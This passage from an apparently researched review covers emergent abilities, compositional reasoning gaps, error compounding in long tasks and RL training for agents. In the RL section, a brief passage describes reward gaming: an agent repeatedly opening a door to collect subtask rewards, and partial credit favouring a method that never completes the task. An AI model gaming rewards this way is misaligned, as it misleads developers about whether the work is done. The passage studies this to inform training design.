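| 350 million | 20% | 4.0 | 0.03% |
| 1.3 billion | 34% | 3.3 | 0.4% |
| 6.7 billion | 52% | 2.4 | 3.7% |
| 175 billion | 78% | 1.1 | 29% |

On a test of 100 such sums, the two smallest models would probably both score zero, the third would score about 4 and the largest about 29. On a graph of those scores, the ability to add would seem to appear somewhere above 7 billion parameters, even though accuracy on single digits rises steadily across all four models.

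According to the formula, requiring all five digits to be right delays the rise in scores but does not make it faster, just as with longer tasks in the previous section. With these numbers, a model scores the same on five digits as a model about 210 times smaller scores on one digit. On a graph with a logarithmic axis for size, the five-digit curve has the same shape as the one-digit curve but lies further to the right. (In practice the one-digit score would level off near 10%, the rate of guessing.) There appears to be a jump because scores are too small to see over a wide range of sizes, and because the largest model is 26 times the size of the next largest.

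The real GPT-3 models behaved much like this when Schaeffer and colleagues had them add four-digit numbers and multiply two-digit ones. Exact-match accuracy on answers of four or five digits seemed to jump as the models grew, but the same outputs improved smoothly when scored by the number of digits that needed changing. With many more test questions, even the smallest model beat chance on exact match. Accuracy also fell roughly geometrically with the length of the answer, as expected from the product rule, although Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge that errors on different digits are not independent. Four models are too few to establish that a curve is smooth between them, so the result from the larger test set is more convincing.

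The paper answers the point about classification by looking at how multiple-choice tests award marks. A model gets the mark if it gives the right option the highest probability. With two options, a model that raises the probability of the right one from 40% to 49% still gets no mark, but a further rise to 51% gets the full mark. The Brier score, which is the squared gap between the model's probability and the truth, improves at both stages, from 0.36 to 0.26 to 0.24. Google's LaMDA models showed jumps on some tasks under multiple-choice grading but not under the Brier score. However, the average over a whole test jumps only if the right option becomes the most probable on many questions at about the same model size, and the grading rule alone doesn't explain why that would happen.

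Many of the claimed examples came from BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests. More than 92% of the emergent abilities that researchers had identified there appeared under exact match or multiple-choice grading. Schaeffer and colleagues also produced jumps on purpose. They gave small image classifiers credit only for classifying every image in a set correctly, which made a smooth rise in accuracy look like a new ability. Schaeffer told Stanford's AI institute, HAI, that larger models had provided no evidence that "the whole is greater than the sum of its parts". The paper makes a narrower claim, attributing some of the reported abilities to the choice of metric and leaving open whether language models have others that do appear suddenly.

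### When only the whole answer is useful

An accountant can't use a total with four correct digits out of five. For that user, only the exact-match scores in the last column of the table matter, and the largest model's score is eight times the next largest model's. That jump is abrupt for the user even though digit accuracy rises steadily, but the steady rise makes the jump easier to foresee. A forecaster could have extended the trend in digit accuracy from the three smaller models to the largest, then raised the result to the fifth power to estimate its exact-match score. The smaller models' exact-match scores of 0, 0 and 4% would have left the forecaster with almost no trend to extend.

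This method works only if the partial score measures progress on the skill the whole task needs. Lubana, Kawaguchi and colleagues (2024), in *A Percolation Model of Emergence*, object that counting wrong digits doesn't reflect how addition works. If the right answer is 21, the answers 22 and 11 get the same score because each has one wrong digit, though 22 is much closer.

Measuring the distance from the right answer would not solve the problem either. Someone who adds each column correctly but never carries would answer 13,693 to the sum above. Three of the five digits are right and the total is only 10 too low, so this person looks nearly competent by both measures. Yet they will get almost every sum that needs a carry wrong until they learn to carry, and neither score helps predict when that will happen. An agent's checklist score can mislead in the same way if most of the items test work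 that doesn't require the skill the agent lacks.

### How single skills combine

Other researchers in 2023 and 2024 set the choice of metric aside and asked how a model comes to have all the skills that a task combines. Okawa, Lubana and colleagues (2023), in *Compositional Abilities Emerge Multiplicatively*, start with a toy model of training. At each time step, the model has a fixed chance p of learning any ability it still lacks. It learns each ability independently and never forgets one. After t steps, the chance that it has learned all n abilities is

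$$P = \left(1 - (1-p)^t\right)^n.$$

The formula looks like the product rule, but it multiplies the probabilities that a model has learned each skill. It assumes that the model makes no errors when using a skill it has learned.

With p = 0.1, the chance of having learned a single ability exceeds 50% after 7 steps. For a task that needs ten abilities, this takes 26 steps, and for one that needs a hundred, 48. The number of steps grows with the logarithm of the number of abilities, so tasks that are far more complex take only a little longer to learn. Okawa and colleagues infer that a model that keeps training will eventually undergo an "explosion of capabilities".

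They also describe learning as sharper when a task combines more abilities, which is true only relative to the wait beforehand. By the formula, the rise from 10% to 90% takes about 21 steps for one ability, 28 for ten and 29 for a hundred. The time spent below 10% grows much more, from one step to about 15 and then about 36. The chance that a given ability is still missing halves every 6.6 steps, the same steady halving as in the previous section.

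Okawa and colleagues tested their idea on diffusion models, which generate images by gradually removing noise. The training images showed circles or triangles that were red or blue and large or small, but included only four of the eight possible combinations. The researchers asked the models to generate the other four. Automatic classifiers estimated the probability that the shape, colour and size were each correct, and the researchers multiplied the three probabilities to score each image.

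The hardest request was a small blue triangle, which differed in two properties from everything in the training data. By the fourth pass through the data, the model drew roughly the right shapes and sizes, but it strongly favoured red until about the tenth. Around the 20th pass, it learned to use blue in combinations that differed in one property from the training data, and around the 40th, it learned to draw the small blue triangle. The product score for that combination jumped, while a score that added the three properties suggested smooth progress.

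Multiplication explains less of this jump than the paper's title implies. Colour was a bottleneck, so the sudden rise in performance on the whole task came mostly from a sudden rise in performance on colour. Competence at colour was also partial between the 20th and 40th passes. The model could already make some unfamiliar objects blue but not this one, so its skill in one combination did not immediately carry over to another.

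Sometimes competence on the individual concepts did not carry over to a new combination at all. With a different set of four training combinations, the model saw both shapes, both colours and both sizes, yet it drew small triangles when asked for small circles. Further training either failed to correct this error or made the model forget concepts it had already learned. Okawa and colleagues compare their models to the mice and fruit flies used in neuroscience and warn against applying the findings directly to large systems.

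Arora and Goyal (2023), in *A Theory for Emergence of Complex Skills in Language Models*, reach a more optimistic result about combinations of skills. In their theory, understanding a passage of text requires a few randomly drawn skills, such as working out what a pronoun refers to or knowing what city councillors do. They assume that a model's errors on multiple-choice questions about the passages closely follow its excess loss, which is the loss above the minimum set by the unpredictability of language. Under the scaling law they use, excess loss roughly halves when parameter count and training data both grow tenfold.

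Suppose one model makes mistakes on 10% of passages, and a model with ten times the parameters and data makes mistakes on 5%. If the passages are joined in pairs, the larger model makes a mistake on at most 10% of the pairs, and each pair draws on twice as many skills. From this, Arora and Goyal prove that the larger model handles pairs of skills at least as well as the smaller one handled single skills. Another tenfold increase extends this to groups of four skills, and a third to groups of eight. This matches the trade between error rate and task length in the previous section, but each doubling takes about a hundred times the computing power, because parameters and data both grow tenfold.

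Ten thousand skills can form more than 400 trillion groups of four, far more than any training text could contain. A model that can handle even a tenth of these groups must therefore be combining skills it has never seen together. This supports the view that combining skills is a general ability, at least for understanding text.

The proof assumes that skills occur in random combinations and that errors on the test questions track the model's loss. Its result holds for most groups of skills but does not identify which ones, so the model may still perform badly on the group that a given task needs. Arora and Goyal acknowledge that they cannot predict how fast the loss falls within a single field, such as mathematics. Answering a question about a passage that involves four skills is also much less demanding than carrying out four actions in sequence.

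Lubana and colleagues trained a small language model on an artificial language and found sudden improvements that the scoring method could not have caused, since they appeared under every metric, including the loss. The language's grammar fixed the order of words, and other rules determined which words could go together, so that a man could walk but a telephone could not. The model learned the grammar within about 100 training steps. At around 1,000 steps, it went from almost never matching subjects, verbs and objects correctly to almost always doing so. Soon afterwards it also improved abruptly at putting scrambled sentences in order and building sentences from given words, because these tasks shared a rule it had learned.

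Later in training, the model began to accept pairings of things and properties that it had never seen. Lubana and colleagues explain this with *percolation*, a theory from physics about when scattered links join into a network. In this explanation, every thing and every property is a point, and a line connects two points if the training data paired them. If "man" and "lawyer" share one property, the model can infer that a lawyer may have a man's other properties too. When there are few lines, the points form small, separate groups, which limits these inferences. Past a certain number of lines, many groups merge into one large network, and many new inferences become possible at once.

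Each class of things in the experiment had 90 members and 1,800 properties. For a network of that size, the theoretical threshold is about 400 of the 162,000 possible lines. When the researchers added more properties, the transition came later, as the theory predicts. They knew which rules to watch because they had designed the language, but nobody has a comparable list of the rules behind software engineering or scientific research.

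### Predicting a jump in advance

According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, researchers disagree about how unpredictable these jumps are and do not yet know whether new methods will make them easier to forecast.

Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2025) studied five model families on twelve multiple-choice benchmarks in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* They found that each step in calculating a benchmark score from a model's loss weakens the relationship with scale, mainly because the score also depends on the probability the model gives to the wrong options. For example, a model that gives the right option 30% and the three wrong ones 25%, 25% and 20% would answer correctly. A larger model might raise the right option to 40% but give one wrong option 45%, and so answer incorrectly. A forecaster therefore has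 to predict how the probability of specific wrong options changes with scale, which Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues think may be achievable. This limits the remedy proposed in 2023, because a smooth trend in the probability of the right answer is not enough to predict the score.

Chance during training adds a further difficulty. A random seed sets a model's starting parameters and the order of its training data, and most scaling studies train only one model at each size. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained small models to add numbers of up to 35 digits, using 200 different seeds at each size, and then tested them on 40-digit numbers. At many sizes the models fell into two clusters, one that succeeded and one that mostly failed.

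The share of seeds that succeeded rose gradually with model size. The first successes came once models had at least three layers, or at least two attention heads (components that relate tokens to one another) per layer, at sizes well below those where most seeds succeeded. If a fifth of seeds succeed at some size, a developer who trains one model at that size will usually see it fail. If a model at the next size up then succeeds, the developer may conclude that the larger size was necessary. With other seeds, the same experiment would show a smooth trend.

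These clusters persisted under continuous measures, although the mirage argument might suggest they would disappear. For addition, Zhao and colleagues used the loss on the worst token in each answer. This measure is continuous, but a single bad digit dominates it, so it is closer to exact match than to average digit accuracy.

Their experiment on MMLU avoids this problem. They reset the final layers of a Qwen model with 0.5 billion parameters to 80 different random states, then trained it on a mixture of news text and 10% MMLU questions. Some runs scored at least 25%, the rate expected from guessing. Others stayed near zero because they never learned to answer in the required format. The ordinary loss also split into two clusters. Every run of a model three times larger learned the format from the same mixture. Most of this jump therefore came from learning the answer format, a small part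 of the task that the models needed before any other ability could affect their scores.

In a third experiment, small models learned to turn statements into questions, such as "My unicorn does move" into "Does my unicorn move?" The training examples fitted both the correct rule, based on sentence structure, and a wrong rule based on word order. Models with three layers scored around 70% on sentences that distinguished the two rules, because they applied neither consistently. Most models with six layers scored 100%, but some scored zero because they had learned the wrong rule. The partial success of the smaller models did not predict which rule a given six-layer model would learn.

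On this evidence, a forecast based on scale can at best give the probability that the next model will succeed. A developer that trains each large model only once cannot measure that probability directly. It is unclear how much this matters for the largest models, since Zhao and colleagues studied small or partly reset models. Success also generally became more consistent as their models grew.

Changes inside a model can sometimes signal when it will gain an ability during a particular training run. *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (2026) reports on 30 small language models trained with identical settings but different seeds. All of them eventually learned induction, which means continuing a repeated sequence by copying what came next the first time. Induction relies on a simpler component that keeps track of the previous token. The order in which the models formed this component almost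 perfectly predicted the order in which they learned induction (a rank correlation of 0.977). The median warning was 975 training steps, or about 15% of training.

The paper then tested its rule on a language in which tracking the previous token was useful in itself. In ten runs where the models could not acquire induction, the previous-token component formed anyway, and the simple rule gave ten false alarms. A stricter rule that combined several parts of the mechanism gave none. A model can therefore learn one part of a skill for reasons unrelated to the whole, so a forecaster needs to know what else the part is useful for. The method also applies only to abilities whose precursors researchers have already identified, and it has worked only in small models.

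### From short answers to agents

None of these studies had an agent carry out a long task. The GPT-3 models wrote at most five digits, and the multiple-choice tests required a single choice. The image models had to get three properties right in one picture, not complete a sequence of actions. These tasks offer little or no chance to notice and repair a mistake, so they cannot measure how much recovery helps. An early mistake in these tasks also cannot delete a file or use up a budget that later steps need.

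The studies also compare models that differ mainly in size, data or training time, while agent developers also change training methods and tools between versions. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives an example of an improvement that such comparisons miss. Models became sharply better at adding large numbers once researchers prompted them to work step by step, and no trend across model sizes would have predicted when that happened.

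The studies show that an apparent jump in performance on the whole task can come from steady progress on its parts, though in the artificial language the parts jumped too. They provide much less evidence about the effect of task length, because most vary the model and keep the task fixed, and the arithmetic tests that did vary the length of the answer stopped at five digits.

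## Controlled experiments on parts and wholes

Researchers can test the product rule directly by giving one model the parts of a task separately and then combined. They multiply the model's success rates on the parts and compare the result with its measured success rate on the whole. Because the same model does both, differences in size or training between models cannot explain a shortfall. Most of these experiments use short questions with a single right answer that a program can grade.

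### The compositionality gap

In the early 2020s, Ofir Press and colleagues tested language models on two-hop questions, which require combining two facts. For example, naming the river in Mozart's birthplace requires the facts that Mozart was born in Salzburg and that the Salzach runs through Salzburg. They used the term *compositionality gap* for cases in which a model answers both simple questions correctly but gets the combined one wrong. Hosseini, Sordoni and colleagues (2024) recount in *Not All LLM Reasoners Are Created Equal* that the gap did not shrink as GPT-3 models grew.

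*Geo-Spatial Concept Probing of Large Language Models* (2026) defines the gap as the proportion of combined questions that a model gets wrong despite getting every sub-question right. A small gap is not always a good sign, because a model that gets very few sub-questions right will have almost no gap. On the paper's multiple-choice questions, Llama 3 8B had the highest accuracy on combined questions, 54.5%, but also a larger gap than smaller models.

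A large gap also doesn't prove that a model has trouble joining facts. Suppose a model answers any simple question correctly 80% of the time, makes its errors at random, and makes no extra errors when combining two answers. Among the pairs where it answered both simple questions correctly, it will still fail 36% of the combined questions, because it has to get both parts right again. The test therefore shows a gap even though the product rule holds exactly. To detect a problem with joining, researchers must either use parts that the model gets right almost every time or compare its success rate on the whole with the product of its measured rates on the parts.

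*Composition Collapse* (2026) counts only questions for which a model has passed tests on the individual facts. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small model, still failed 12% of these questions at depth 2 (two linked steps), 67% at depth 4 and 80% at depth 8. If the failure rate per step had stayed constant from depth 2, the model would have failed about 40% at depth 8. The comparison is rough because each figure rests on 25 to 66 questions, but it suggests that longer chains added difficulty beyond the compounding of errors at each step.

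### Chained school maths

Hosseini and colleagues compared models' accuracy on pairs of linked questions with the product of their accuracies on the separate questions. They built the pairs from GSM8K, a benchmark of school maths, by making the answer to the first question a number in the second. For example, one first question asks how many female unicorns live in the Scottish Highlands, if a third of the world's 27 unicorns live there and two thirds of those are female. The answer, 6, becomes the size of a locker in the second question, which asks for the size of another locker eight times as large.

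If a model solves a share $S_1$ of the first questions and $S_2$ of the second questions when it sees them alone, the gap is

$$\Delta = S_{\text{pair}} - S_1 \times S_2.$$

A model that solves 90% of each of two sets of questions should solve 81% of the pairs made by chaining them. Most of the models Hosseini and colleagues tested in 2024 solved fewer pairs than this calculation predicted. In four model families, the cheaper model did about as well as the more expensive one on single questions, or slightly worse, but fell short of its predicted rate by 2 to 12 times as much. Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a maths model, solved over 80% of a set of high-school competition problems but under 60% of the chained school questions.

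Multiplying the separate success rates gives a fair baseline here because the researchers matched the questions by the size of the answers, not by subject or difficulty. The segments of a real task share files, tools and subject matter, so a model that succeeds on one is more likely to succeed on the next. This may partly explain why GPT-5.5 did much better than the product on APIFlow-Bench's software chains, while most models did worse than the product on chained maths.

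Hosseini and colleagues found that distraction explained part of the shortfall. Several models solved the first question less often when a second one followed, typically because they overlooked a word such as "each" and left out a step. Memorized test questions did not explain the shortfall, because most models did about as well on the second questions after the researchers changed a number in them.

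The remaining shortfall came from the second question. Models that had answered the first question correctly still solved the second less often than when it was asked alone. Having another question in the prompt did little harm by itself, but models had trouble when the second question required their own answer to the first.

In the same study, the researchers trained Gemma 2 27B further on solutions to school-maths questions. Its accuracy on single questions kept rising for 400 training steps, but its accuracy on pairs rose for the first 100 steps and then fell, a decline that tracking only single questions would have missed.

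*Faith and Fate* (2023), by Nouha Dziri and colleagues, studied longer chains of reasoning, including multiplication and logic puzzles in which the solver uses clues to work out who lives in which house. Meyerson and colleagues cite it for the finding that a model's chance of getting a single long answer right falls exponentially with the answer's length. The product rule predicts the same decline, so the decline alone is not evidence that models have trouble combining steps.

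Dziri and colleagues' explanation, as summarized in *On the Fragility of Tasks under Composition* (Li, Brockmoeller and colleagues, 2026), is that models match solution patterns from their training data instead of learning systematic procedures. If so, a model might do well on familiar pieces but fail when a problem combines them in an unfamiliar way.

*Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) makes a related theoretical argument that even perfect scores on the parts cannot rule out failure on the whole, unless there is some further reason to think that performance carries over. Partway through a compound task, a model has to keep track of earlier results and use them, which it never has to do when it performs one part alone. Its accuracy on single parts places no limit on its error rate in that situation.

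### Web tasks joined in sequence

In *Exposing Limitations of Language Model Agents in Sequential-Task Compositions on the Web*, Furuta, Matsuo and colleagues (2023) ran a similar comparison with agents. They built 50 tasks by joining two to eight simple ones with "and then". One task was to move some checkbox selections, enter a password and close a pop-up window. An attempt succeeded only if the agent completed every part.

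The table compares the measured rates with a rough prediction that assumes every part has the average success rate for simple tasks. Most of the joined tasks had two or three parts.

| Agents | Simple tasks | Product, 2 parts | Product, 8 parts | Measured, joined tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 with prompts (average) | 94.0% | 88% | 61% | 24.9% |
| Small models fine-tuned on the simple tasks (average) | 85.4% | 73% | 28% | 54.8% |
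| HTML-T5++, the best fine-tuned model | 95.2% | 91% | 67% | 61.5% |

The GPT-3.5 agents did far worse on the joined tasks than the product predicts, even for eight parts. The best GPT-4 agent reached 56.0%, also below the eight-part prediction. The fine-tuned models came much closer to the product, although they had only about 3 billion parameters and were not trained on any joined tasks.

The difference is partly due to the GPT agents' prompts, which included worked examples that earlier researchers had tailored to the simple tasks. On the joined tasks, most of these agents received examples for no more than two of the parts. The fall from 94.0% to 24.9% therefore reflects missing examples as well as the difficulty of joining tasks. In the failed runs, agents often skipped a necessary step or chose the wrong type of action, such as typing instead of clicking.

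The product was still a useful guide to which joined tasks were hardest. Across the 50 tasks, its correlation with the measured success rate was 0.69, so it accounted for about half of the variation. Success was also lower on tasks with longer instructions and more deeply nested web pages.

Furuta and colleagues then changed only the wording of the instructions, asking for "B after A" instead of "A and then B." Both wordings require the same actions in the same order, but average success fell from 54.8% to 31.0% for the fine-tuned models and from 24.9% to 18.0% for the GPT-3.5 agents. Testing each part separately does not measure the ability to work out their order.

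### Execution with the plan supplied

A model can fail a long task because it planned badly, lacked some knowledge, or made mistakes in carrying out a good plan. Sinha and colleagues designed their running-total task to test only the execution of a plan. In each turn, the model is given a word and has to look up its number, add that number to the total and report the new total. The model needs no plan, because it is told what to do in each turn, and no outside knowledge, because the prompt contains the list of words and numbers.

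The researchers scored each turn against the model's own previous total. If the model reports 50 when the total should be 40, then adds 7 and reports 57, the second turn counts as correct. A falling score therefore means the model is making new mistakes more often, not just carrying old ones forward.

All but the smallest models got the first turn right nearly every time, but the best of them, Qwen3-32B answering without written reasoning, had less than a 50% chance of completing 15 turns without an error. With a constant accuracy of 99% per turn, its chance would have stayed above 50% for 68 turns. A 50% chance of completing 15 turns corresponds to an average accuracy of about 95.5% per turn.

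Testing the parts separately helped locate the problem. The models were almost perfect at looking up numbers and at adding two given numbers, even over long sequences. Their accuracy declined slowly when they had to add given numbers to a running total, and faster when they also had to look up the numbers. The whole task, unlike the two simpler tests, required them to keep track of a changing total while doing something else.

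As a run goes on, the record of earlier turns gets longer and collects more of the model's own errors. Length alone made the smaller models less accurate, and they did even worse when the researchers planted wrong totals in the record. Models with more than 200 billion parameters were still almost perfect at turn 100 when every earlier total had been corrected, but they too became less accurate as the researchers planted more wrong totals.

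Sinha and colleagues call the effect of past errors *self-conditioning*. They suggest that it comes from training models to predict text, since the most likely continuation of a series of wrong answers is another wrong answer. This would explain why the effect persists in larger models, which are better at predicting likely continuations.

With reasoning switched on, Qwen3 models did not show the effect, even when every earlier answer in their context was wrong. Sinha and colleagues offer two possible reasons. Reinforcement learning may have trained these models to produce a correct answer instead of a likely one. The software also removes the reasoning from earlier turns, so the model reasons about each new turn without it. Some evidence supports the second explanation, because models without reasoning also stayed accurate for more turns when their context included only the most recent ones.

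Telling models to recheck their earlier totals was less effective. Gemma 3 models improved at first, but their accuracy collapsed once the checks had used up their context window (the amount of text a model can take in at once). Qwen3 reasoning models barely improved, partly because they made arithmetic errors during the checks.

Reasoning models still differed widely in how many additions they could do in a single reply. At 80% accuracy, GPT-5 managed 2,176, Claude Sonnet 4 managed 432 and Gemini 2.5 Pro managed 120. All three would presumably score close to 100% on a single addition, so testing that subtask alone could hardly have distinguished them.

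Sinha and colleagues acknowledge that a good result on this task does not guarantee reliable execution elsewhere. Real agents choose among many possible actions and can often undo a mistake. The researchers estimated that between 20% and 48% of annotated failures on three agent benchmarks resembled self-conditioning, but they caution that judging individual steps in such runs is subjective.

### A million moves without an error

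Meyerson and colleagues solved the million-move Towers of Hanoi puzzle with a system that used a fresh model call for each move, so it could not condition on its own errors in this way. In previous tests, models received the whole puzzle at once, and their success rate dropped to zero beyond five or six disks (31 or 63 moves).

Voting removed most of the remaining errors. The voting formula in the theory section assumes that each sample gives either the right answer, with probability $p$, or a single wrong one. Swapping the right and wrong votes in any sequence where the right answer wins produces a sequence where the wrong answer wins. If winning requires a lead of $k$ votes, the original sequence has $k$ more right votes than wrong ones, so it is $(p/(1-p))^k$ times as likely as the swapped one.

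If one sample in a thousand is wrong, each additional vote in the required lead cuts the error rate on a move by a factor of about a thousand. The lead needs to grow only with the logarithm of the number of moves, so the total cost rises only slightly faster than the length of the task.

This works only if each call handles a very small piece of the task. If a call makes m moves, each correct with probability $p$, and the votes compare whole answers, a sample is fully correct with probability $p^m$. When the pieces are long, nearly every sample contains an error, and few samples agree. In Meyerson and colleagues' formula, the expected cost is proportional to $1/p^{m-1}$. With an error rate of one in a thousand, dividing the task into pieces of 1,000 moves costs 2.7 times as much as voting on single moves, and pieces of 10,000 moves about 22,000 times as much.

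The researchers therefore needed a task that they could divide in advance into steps with one right answer each, so that correct samples would match exactly. Because they knew the right move for any position, they could measure each model's error rate on a sample of moves, then choose the model and the required lead before the full run. Few real projects meet all these conditions. The steps often become clear only after some of the work is done, and two good programs or paragraphs rarely match word for word.

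Meyerson and colleagues suggest using a model to judge whether two answers are equivalent. They also report promising early results with a system that divides multiplication problems into smaller ones on its own. They expect planning to be harder to handle this way than execution because planning is more open-ended.

The result favours the rate claim under these conditions. The researchers measured success rates on isolated moves and correctly predicted from them that a lead of three votes would be enough. The prediction worked because each call in the full run presented almost the same situation as the isolated test. In the running-total task and the chained maths questions, by contrast, models had to work from their own earlier output.

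Voting helped much less in experiments by Sinha and colleagues. Taking the majority answer from many samples of Gemma 3 12B at each turn let it complete only slightly longer runs. One likely reason is that every sample read the same record of earlier errors, so they tended to be wrong at the same time. Voting also fails when most samples are wrong, and without reasoning, the model could not reliably do even two additions in a turn.

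Errors that recur across samples were a problem in the puzzle too. On some moves, the system produced two wrong votes in a row more often than chance would predict, especially when it tried to repair badly formatted answers. Answers longer than about 700 tokens were wrong roughly one time in ten, compared with about one in a thousand for shorter ones. Discarding long and badly formatted answers removed many of the repeated errors.

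### Tests from 2026

If models have trouble combining steps, giving them the answer to every step should not be enough for them to solve the whole problem. *Solving Every Step Is Not Enough* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 354 maths problems. A stronger model wrote a list of intermediate steps for each problem. Six models, with between 8 and 671 billion parameters, tried each step separately. They also tried the full problem with no help, with the list of steps, and with the list plus the correct answer to every step.

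Wang and colleagues use the term "composition gap" for problems where a model solves every tested step separately but never solves the full problem, even when given the answers to those steps. Depending on the model, between 33% and 48% of the problems fell into this gap, or between 24% and 37% after apparent grading errors were removed. On one problem, Qwen3-8B solved both steps in all eight attempts but failed all eight attempts at the full problem when given both answers.

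These percentages do not show how common such failures are. The researchers selected problems that one small model had failed as a whole but solved in parts, which made a gap more likely. They also counted a step as solved if any of eight attempts succeeded, and a model that succeeds on 20% of attempts passes that test 83% of the time. This matters less when the model receives the answers to the steps, because it does not have to solve them again.

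A more serious difficulty is that the researchers did not separately test the final step, which turns the intermediate answers into the solution. They left it out because its answer is essentially the answer to the whole problem. Some models may have lacked the skill for that step, which would produce the same pattern as a general weakness at joining parts.

Supplying the parts made a much bigger difference in a small trial with ten programming problems. The model succeeded in 6.5% of attempts with no help, 41.2% with a list of steps, and 88.8% when it also received working code for those steps. Most of the difficulty was in planning and writing the parts rather than combining them.

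Reasoning step by step does not always help either. *When Capabilities Fail to Compose* (2026) tested four models that take audio as input. Asking them to reason improved all four on factual questions, by between 2 and 15 percentage points, but on maths questions two improved and two got worse.

For newer models, some of the clearest evidence comes from Li, Brockmoeller and colleagues, who put several unrelated questions in one prompt. They kept only questions that a model had answered correctly in all three separate attempts, and remeasured its accuracy on single questions in fresh runs. Because no question depended on another, a wrong answer to one could not make the next answer wrong.

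Claude Opus 5 still lost about 7 percentage points of accuracy per question when it answered ten questions at a time from GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. A loss of that size matters if all the answers have to be right. If a model's accuracy falls from 98% to 91% per question, then by the product rule its chance of getting all ten right falls from 82% to 39%.

The cause appears to be that models reason less about each question when they are given more of them. In the typical model and dataset, reasoning per question shrank roughly in proportion to $k^{-0.54}$, where k is the number of questions. With ten questions, each received about 29% of the reasoning it would have received alone. Models could still answer questions that needed little reasoning, but they often failed on those that needed a lot. Accuracy did not drop on two datasets whose questions require little reasoning.

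Most responses used less than a quarter of the context window, so the models had enough space. They also had the necessary skill, but they put too little effort into each part of the whole task. Success rates on isolated subtasks can therefore be too optimistic, because the models put more effort into a subtask when it is given alone.

Some of these gaps are smaller in stronger models. On random batches of six GPQA-Diamond questions, this time not limited to ones the model could already solve, Claude Opus 5 lost 0.9 percentage points, Qwen3.8 27B lost 4.0, and an older 7-billion-parameter model trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning lost 25.5. The Qwen3 reasoning models of 2025 already showed no self-conditioning on the running-total test. The large gaps in chained school maths and joined web tasks come from models of 2023 and 2024, so they are weak evidence about current models.

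Choosing which questions to batch together can also reduce the loss without a better model. Li and colleagues put the questions most likely to fail in smaller batches and the others in larger ones. On GPQA-Diamond, this kept Claude Opus 5 within half a percentage point of its accuracy on single questions, and it generated 24% fewer tokens. However, the researchers first had to measure which questions failed when batched with others. When they used a predictor to sort new questions instead, Claude Opus 5 lost 2 points and saved almost no tokens.

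## Training experiments that turn occasional success into reliable success

The way developers train models gives a causal reason to believe the forecast claim, that reliable completion follows soon after occasional success. In *reinforcement learning* (RL), a model attempts a task many times, a program or a person scores each attempt, and training makes the behaviour in high-scoring attempts more likely. The model must therefore succeed at least occasionally to produce successful examples to learn from, however close its failures come.

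### How often a model must succeed to learn

GRPO, a widely used RL method, has a model attempt the same problem several times and compares the results. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, give the weight of attempt i in training as

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)},$$

where the reward $r_i$ is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. If one attempt in 64 succeeds, it gets a weight of about 7.9, and each failure gets about −0.13. If all 64 fail, every reward equals the average and the model has nothing to learn from.

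If a model succeeds on 1% of attempts, about 47% of 64-attempt batches contain at least one success, which is enough to begin training. On a task of twenty independent steps that each succeed half the time, the model completes about one attempt in a million, so only about one batch in 16,000 contains a success. If each step succeeds 80% of the time, 52% of batches contain one.

A moderate improvement in the steps can therefore turn whole-task training from useless to effective. It can then reduce step errors faster, which is a reason to expect jumps in performance even if those errors would otherwise fall at a steady rate.

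The training signal becomes scarce again near perfect reliability. A batch with no failures is as uninformative as one with no successes, and a model that succeeds 99% of the time fails at least once in only 47% of batches. Each time the failure rate falls tenfold, such as from 1% to 0.1%, it takes ten times as many attempts to produce the same number of failures.

### Getting round a missing signal

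Developers have several ways to avoid starting RL with a success rate near zero. They typically train the agent on demonstrations first, according to *Environments as Scaffold* (2026). They can also reward subtasks. If each of the twenty steps earns its own reward, half of all attempts earn the first reward and a quarter earn the second. As the model improves at the early steps, more attempts reach the later ones.

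Shoaeinaeini and Harrison (2026), in *Skill-Latent Rewards*, trained agents in simple grid worlds, including one where an agent has to fetch a key and open a door to reach its goal. One model identified the subtask that the agent was working on, and another wrote a reward for that subtask. Agents learned faster and more consistently with these rewards than with a reward for the final goal alone.

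Subtask rewards can also reinforce the wrong behaviour. An agent that gets a reward every time it opens a door could open and close the same door indefinitely. Rewarding each subtask only once prevents this, but training on partial credit can still favour a method that never completes the whole task. Suppose a task has five checks, each worth a fifth of the reward. A method that always passes four checks and never the fifth would average 0.8 per run, while one that completes the task in 60% of runs and passes two checks in the rest would average only 0.76.

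*Long-Horizon Language Model Reinforcement Learning via Progressive Point Matching* (2026) describes a similar trade-off. If the agent is rewarded only for the final outcome, the number of attempts it needs to reach a given success rate grows exponentially with the length of the task. Rewarding intermediate points avoids this growth but steers the agent towards a worse solution if the points lie on a poor route.

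Training on progressively harder tasks can still use a simple reward for success. In *LEACL* (2026), a language model divides robot-arm tasks into subtasks, and an automatic procedure uses them to move the robot from easier to harder tasks. This removes the need for hand-designed subtask rewards, which can introduce bias, according to the paper.

Another method starts the agent partway through the task. In the twenty-step example, the agent might first start with nineteen steps already done and succeed half the time. Once training has raised its success rate on the last step to 95%, it starts one step earlier and succeeds 0.5 × 0.95 = 48% of the time. By the time it starts from the beginning, with nineteen trained steps ahead of one untrained step's worth of difficulty, its success rate is still

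$$0.5 \times 0.95^{19} \approx 19\%.$$

The agent never has to learn from successes that occur once in a million attempts.

Du, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Depth Before Breadth*, trained language-model agents by working backward along successful runs, then letting the agents explore situations those runs had not visited. The researchers also rewarded the agents separately for reaching a more solvable state and for finishing from there. A model with 7 billion parameters reached 96.1% success on ALFWorld, a set of household tasks in a text game, and 82.6% in WebShop, a simulated online shop.

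The method requires that someone has already completed the task and that developers can restart the environment partway through. They can do this with a simulated shop, but they can't return a real customer to the middle of a conversation. Where developers can restart a task midway or score its parts, success on the parts is a reason to expect progress on the whole task, even if no agent has completed it yet.

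### Whether RL only makes existing successes more frequent

RL might raise pass@1 towards the pass@k that a model already had, without enabling it to solve anything new. Yue and colleagues tested this on maths, code and visual reasoning, using open models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. They compared each RL-trained model with its *base model*, the model before RL. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the base models overtook them when k reached the tens or hundreds. On Minerva, a maths benchmark, the largest base model solved about 9% more of the problems at k = 128.

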